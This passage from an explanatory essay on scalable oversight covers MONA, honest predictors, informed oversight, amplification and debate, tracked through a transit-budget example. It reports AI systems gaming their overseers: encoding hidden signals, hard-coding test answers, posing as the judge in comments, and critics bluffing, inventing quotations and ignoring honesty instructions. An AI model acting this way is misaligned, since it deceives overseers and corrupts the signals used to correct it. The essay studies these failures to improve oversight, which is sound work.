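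Exploits can also return if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by letting a frozen model make the decision and checking the result. The policy again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to the frozen model. The researchers warn that a similar problem could arise if the overseer asks better forecasters for help. The forecasters might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, but never mention that the reward depends on cheating.

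This matters for an amplified overseer because H's assistants are forecasters of this kind. If H asks a copy of the current model how well a checklist will work out, the copy may predict the finished budget's score, including any points awarded by mistake. To avoid this, H would have to ask whether the checklist covers what the line needs, and the copy would have to answer that question instead of the easier one about the score.

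Heath also tried replacing the exact approval with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent never exploited the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and they mostly failed at the task. An agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to have learned to block a camera and push in two, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

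MONA isn't meant to prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, a policy can write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, and that the researchers discouraged it by penalising long programs. Flattery and a budget that omits the pipes are also one-step exploits. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. They recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but H's team can't tell that a budget is too large a step if the team doesn't know what it is missing.

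According to Filan, Richard Ngo objects to myopic training because the overseer's forecast can be wrong. If an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, a reader may imagine the finished book and approve the paragraph without realising that the book will turn into propaganda. The approval then rewards the first step of a long plan that the reader would have rejected.

MONA also gives up some performance, though less than imitation does. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn after each step, the MONA policy chooses

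$$\pi_{\mathrm{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a),$$

where $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward expected if the policy takes action $a$ and the expert $\pi$ then takes over. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this policy earns at least as much as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator only equals the expert. However, the reward here is the measured one, so a policy can also beat the expert by exploiting errors in it. MONA would probably not find moves like AlphaGo's famous Move 37, which top players took for a blunder, because an overseer wouldn't have approved the move in advance. Christiano had the same worry about overseers that accept only what they understand.

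### A predictor with no reward for persuading anyone

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes removing the overseer's approval from training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a model that only estimates the probability that statements are true. They criticise RL from human feedback because it rewards outputs according to their effect on the people who judge them. Their predictor instead learns from a fixed set of data, and its training does not depend on what its answers later cause anyone to believe or do.

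The data also separates facts from claims. If an old report puts the cost of a line at $1.9 billion, the data records that the line's engineers claimed this, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim was true. Measured final costs can be recorded as facts. The predictor could then learn that cities tend to underestimate such costs, even if every reader of the reports believed the estimates.

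Bengio and colleagues give a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that could cause serious harm despite a safety check on its outputs:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\mathrm{bad}} \times R_{\mathrm{shell}}.$$

$R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training can multiply this by 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. As with quantilisation, safety depends on bad outcomes being rare at the start and on a limit to how much optimisation can favour them.

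These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to occur by chance, and training doesn't reward the harm itself. Their argument is theoretical. They specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it.

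Bengio and colleagues also assume that facts will usually be a simpler explanation of the data than a model of what people say. This resembles the hope that a direct translator will be simpler than a human simulator, which the earlier Game of Life example gives reason to doubt. They admit that they only partly solve the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

Their bound doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes. If the data contains nothing about pipes, the predictor may underestimate the cost of the harbour line just as H would. Training wouldn't have rewarded it for the mistake, so premise 2 would fail here. But a predictor doesn't design transit lines, so H would need another system to propose plans and would use the predictor to choose among them. If that system searches for the plan with the highest predicted chance of success, it may find one that the predictor overrates.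 Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such combined systems to other work, and Christiano's argument about search at run time fully applies to them.

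## Making the overseer harder to exploit

Limiting optimisation does not make H's team any more aware of the pipes and cables. Other remedies target premise 1 by improving the overseer. They give the overseer the information the policy has, combine several judgments, control how much any one reader sees, or reward a second model for finding faults.

### What the overseer has to know

An overseer's score can be safe to maximise even if the overseer is often wrong. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent B that rewards a weaker agent A. A produces an output $y$ with real value $U(y)$, and B scores it $B(y)$. If the score is an "efficient" estimate of the value relative to A, then from A's point of view maximising one is the same as maximising the other. Efficient here means that A can't predict which way the score is wrong:

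$$\mathbb{E}_A\left[B(y) - U(y)\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } y,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average given everything A knows.

Suppose H estimates that a tunnel will cost $900 million, but the true cost could be anywhere from $600 million to $1.2 billion. If the policy has no more information than H, it can't use this uncertainty to raise its score. But if it has data showing that the ground is soft, or that the budget omits $300 million of pipes, it can predict H's mistake. The overseer therefore needs all the information the policy has. Christiano calls this problem informed oversight.

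A smarter overseer doesn't automatically have this knowledge, because while producing an output, the policy may think of things the overseer never considers. In one of Arbital's examples, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. The policy can easily make one, but the overseer can't tell it from a picture with a message and has to give both the same score. The policy knows which kind it made, but has no incentive to make the kind the overseer wants.

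A commenter on the article points out that a short proof can show that a picture isn't clean, but not that it is. Similarly, anyone who knows about the pipes can quickly show that a budget leaves them out, but nobody can briefly prove that a budget leaves nothing out. The difficulty is getting someone who knows about an omission to tell the overseer.

One option discussed on Arbital is to let the overseer see the model's thoughts, which requires the overseer to understand something about how the model works. Christiano has said that the overseer needs to know the facts the model knows, which is less demanding than understanding everything the model does. Even this is hard to guarantee, because an overseer who studies the model's training data may not find everything the model learned from it. The overseer also can't simply reject plans whose consequences it doesn't fully understand, because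 every plan has some consequences it doesn't understand.

### Why a smarter overseer may not be enough

Christiano's first defence against a policy that exploits its reward is to inspect each action before carrying it out. Some attacks would still succeed, either because the overseer doesn't recognise them or because merely looking at them does the damage. He hopes an overseer can handle these too, because it can be smarter than the agent attacking it and can have some access to the agent's thinking. A defender normally has to guard every weak point because an attacker needs only one, but an overseer that can watch the attacker think can concentrate on the attack being planned.

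This helps most if the policy is planning something. But as Wei Dai objected, training can find an attack that the policy never thought of. If training removed the pipes only because short budgets scored slightly better, the policy's reasoning would contain no plan for H to discover and no knowledge of the pipes for H to use.

The policy in this example satisfies Arbital's condition because it can't predict H's mistake. Training can still reward behavior that benefits from the mistake, because comparing scores doesn't require predicting it. An efficient score therefore protects H from mistakes the policy can predict, but a long search can still find others.

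A smarter overseer should still make fewer mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write adversarial outputs. These outputs scored highly with a separate "gold-standard" judge and on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that relies on AI judges. Policies trained against simpler judges did not do well with the gold-standard judge. A developer who trusted that judge would have wrongly concluded that better judges had solved the problem.

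### Voting on answers that differ

Christiano's proposal for reducing random failures, reliability amplification, has three copies of a model discuss a task and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system chooses at random among those with the most votes. A simple majority vote on the answers themselves would work only if correct answers matched, and three good planners will probably propose three different transit lines.

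Let $\varepsilon$ be the small probability that a copy is bad. Two or more of the three are bad with probability about $3\varepsilon^2$, which is small enough to ignore. Exactly one is bad with probability about $3\varepsilon$. If the system then picked a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, for a failure rate of $\varepsilon$, which is no better than asking one copy. The improvement depends entirely on whether the good copies can recognise good proposals.

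Christiano gives an example in which each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies that picked good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, there may be no way to get the failure rate below 1%.

Voting also has to remove errors faster than amplification adds them. Suppose H consults ten assistants and a single bad answer spoils the verdict. The verdict is then wrong with probability of about $10\varepsilon$, and a majority of three independent verdicts is wrong with probability of about

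$$3(10\varepsilon)^2 = 300\varepsilon^2.$$

This is lower than $\varepsilon$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 300. If assistants mislead H once in 1,000 answers, the round ends with about 3 errors in 10,000. If they mislead H once in 100 answers, it ends with nearly 3 errors in 100, so the problem gets worse.

Christiano also expects the procedure to make the system somewhat less capable, since the copies spend time arguing about each other's proposals. He warns that it fails if the bad copy is much more capable than the good ones. Voting also makes a shared blind spot slightly worse. If each of three copies independently forgets the pipes 90% of the time, at least two of them will forget the pipes 97% of the time.

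### Splitting up dangerous inputs

Some inputs make an overseer fail almost every time, no matter how many copies of it vote. Security amplification is meant to make such inputs harder to find. Christiano measures success by how hard it is to find a bad input, because even a rare one is dangerous if something is searching for it. If each round of amplification multiplied that difficulty, the search might eventually become impractical.

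His proposed method is meta-execution, in which no single person or copy looks at the whole input. H might receive only a label for the budget, then ask one copy what the budget's fourth line covers and another how that line affects the total. An overseer that works through such small messages is called a low-bandwidth overseer, while a high-bandwidth overseer reads whole documents. *Universality and security amplification*, also by Christiano, outlines the argument for meta-execution. If every sufficiently simple question is safe to consider, and a group of corrigible individuals is itself corrigible, then the group could safely answer a question that would be dangerous for one person to read.

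For instance, an agent might fail whenever it sees a particular phrase. A group of copies of the agent could work out what a sentence means with each copy seeing only one word, so that no copy reads the phrase. An attacker would then have to get the group to produce the phrase itself, which is harder if the copies choose their words partly at random. Similarly, if H never reads a budget's reassuring summary as a whole, the summary can't keep H from checking the figures.

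Christiano is less sure about arguments that convince people more than they should. The group could check whether each step follows, without relying on how convincing the whole argument feels. But H might find an argument convincing, then review the reasoning behind that judgment and find it convincing too, and so on at every level. In that case, further rounds of security amplification would never remove the weakness, though Christiano isn't certain it should count as a weakness if the argument passes every review.

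Missing pipes don't appear in any line of the budget, so a copy that sees only one line is even less likely than H to notice them. Splitting up the input protects readers from things that would overwhelm or mislead them, but someone still has to ask what is missing.

Christiano acknowledges that security amplification removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human. It would leave flaws that the learning process introduces and any limits on what the model can learn. He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own. He also says that security amplification can't directly protect an overseer from the model it is training, because each round's distillation already depends on informed oversight. His plan therefore still needs an overseer who knows what the policy knows.

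Hubinger doubted that a low-bandwidth overseer would be competitive with other systems. Interest in the idea seems to have faded, and one reader who later searched LessWrong found only one passing mention in three years.

### Rewarding a critic

Debate is a more active line of research, and it gives a second AI a reason to tell the overseer what a budget leaves out. In the original proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), two AIs argue before a judge, and whatever one wins the other loses. Researchers hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing it. In an early success, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to argue for assigned answers to questions about a text, which made judges more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

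*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can stop a policy from exploiting a weaker judge in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The policy was a Google model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. In debate training, the researchers used these answers only to measure results. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

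In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the share of favourable votes became the reward, $r$. In debate, the same model also played a critic that read the solution and wrote a short case against it. The judge read both before voting, and the critic received a reward of $1-r$. Both roles could reason privately before writing. The researchers also trained a policy with rewards for correct answers, to estimate the best result that training with a judge could produce.

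| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. The policy learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer and the policy's accuracy levelled off near its peak. This would be valuable on tasks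 without known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

The evidence that debate reaches a higher peak is limited to three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with correct answers. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate's learning rate was also a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower learning might explain part of the judge's stability, so a baseline trained equally slowly would be a useful comparison.

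In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The baseline policy quickly exploited this judge. A critique slowed this, and letting the policy reply to the critique slowed it further. With this extra round, accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge with a single critique. The extra round did not help with the stronger judge, whose performance was already stable.

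Some simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, the policy exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. Asking the policy to write numbered steps also led to worse exploitation in the end.

It is less clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the policy. Untrained critics did no better than the baseline in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic as well as the policy in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. They selected the best of several outputs instead of training the models, which may not have put enough pressure on a fixed critic to expose its weaknesses.

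### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, report that accuracy then collapsed. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words stabilised training, though a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that a model trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

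Even with a limit, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training. It found real gaps in some solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other player had misread the question. Its standard instructions told it to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, but training it for reward taught it to ignore them. When the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers, training soon taught it to ignore that instruction too and solve the problems.

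In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that the critic's behaviour harmed the judge's decisions more. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, with a weaker Llama model as the judge. The proposals became more accurate than those of a model trained without a critic. But in the longer debates, the judge began to reject more and more correct proposals after about 50 training steps.

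The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh and emotional language. In the longer debates, it sometimes agreed at first that a proposal looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge was also swayed by the critic, but more slowly. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be false, or having both players make their final statements at the same time.

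Wells and colleagues present results from a single random seed, and they tuned their prompts more for debate than for the baseline. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. These limitations don't account for the spurious critiques, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic behaved similarly until they restricted it.

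### Does debate remove exploitation or move it?

Both studies suggest that debate partly moves exploitation from the model that writes solutions to the model that criticises them. This can still be an improvement, because the judge then makes a less harmful kind of mistake. Earlier, $J$ was the share of correct answers that a judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones. With invented numbers:

| State of the judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | $J$ |
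|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Fooled by the solution's author | 98% | 90% | 0.08 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20% | 5% | 0.15 |

The judge in the last row misjudges most correct solutions, but correct solutions still earn a reward four times as often as wrong ones. This may be why the proposals in Wells and colleagues' experiment kept improving while the judge got worse. But if the critic wins every time, $J$ falls to zero and the reward no longer favors correct solutions.

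When a critic wins by bluffing, its win is also poor evidence that the judge would catch a real flaw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles, without training the models. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In their rewritten post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they instead emphasise that the judge must have a minimum level of ability, so it isn't settled why debate helped in some pairings and not others.

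The condition on the critic matters most for the transit budget. If the model has information about the pipes but has learned to omit it, a critic trained from the same model has an incentive to mention them. Debate then works as a form of informed oversight because it gives the judge the policy's information. But the critic can't mention the pipes if the model has no information about them, so H's team hears only complaints about the depot.

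A critic that knows the right answer may still fail to convince the overseer. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to judge solutions accurately, but was slow to learn how to convince the frozen judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it was too resistant to changing its verdict. Similarly, a critic who is right about the pipes could fail to convince H because they can't prove it in 150 words.

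Rewarding the critic only for verified claims can discourage bluffing. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to examine everything an agent does, while a fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims. The monitor earns $c$ for exposing real deception, earns nothing for correctly reporting that there is none, and loses $c$ for a false claim or a missed deception. The agent receives a penalty when the verifier confirms a claim. In tests on small models, this reduced deception more than the strongest alternatives.

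Li and colleagues prove that monitoring and behaviour can both remain honest despite some mistakes by the verifier. A correct report is worth at least $c$ more than an incorrect one. If every verdict is off by less than $c/2$, the errors on the two reports total less than $c$, so the correct report still scores higher. The penalty for deceit must also exceed what the agent gains from it. But the limit applies to the verifier's worst error, so the guarantee can fail if the verifier badly misjudges even one kind of case. More generally, penalising only the deception that an overseer detects can favour deception that it misses.

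Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because developers would keep only the model's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But in their experiments the solver and critic share one set of parameters, so the model that writes solutions after training has also learned to bluff.

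In iterated amplification, that model would later advise H. Whether it would bluff there may depend on how it understood its role as critic. In the experiments on inoculation prompting, cheating spread much less when the instructions allowed it. A critic told to be an honest broker is forbidden to bluff, but training rewards it for bluffing anyway. Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the critic to make the strongest possible case against each solution, and it behaved the same way in debates. Critics trained with the two instructions could still differ in how honest they are elsewhere, which would be easy to test before using either one to help the next overseer.
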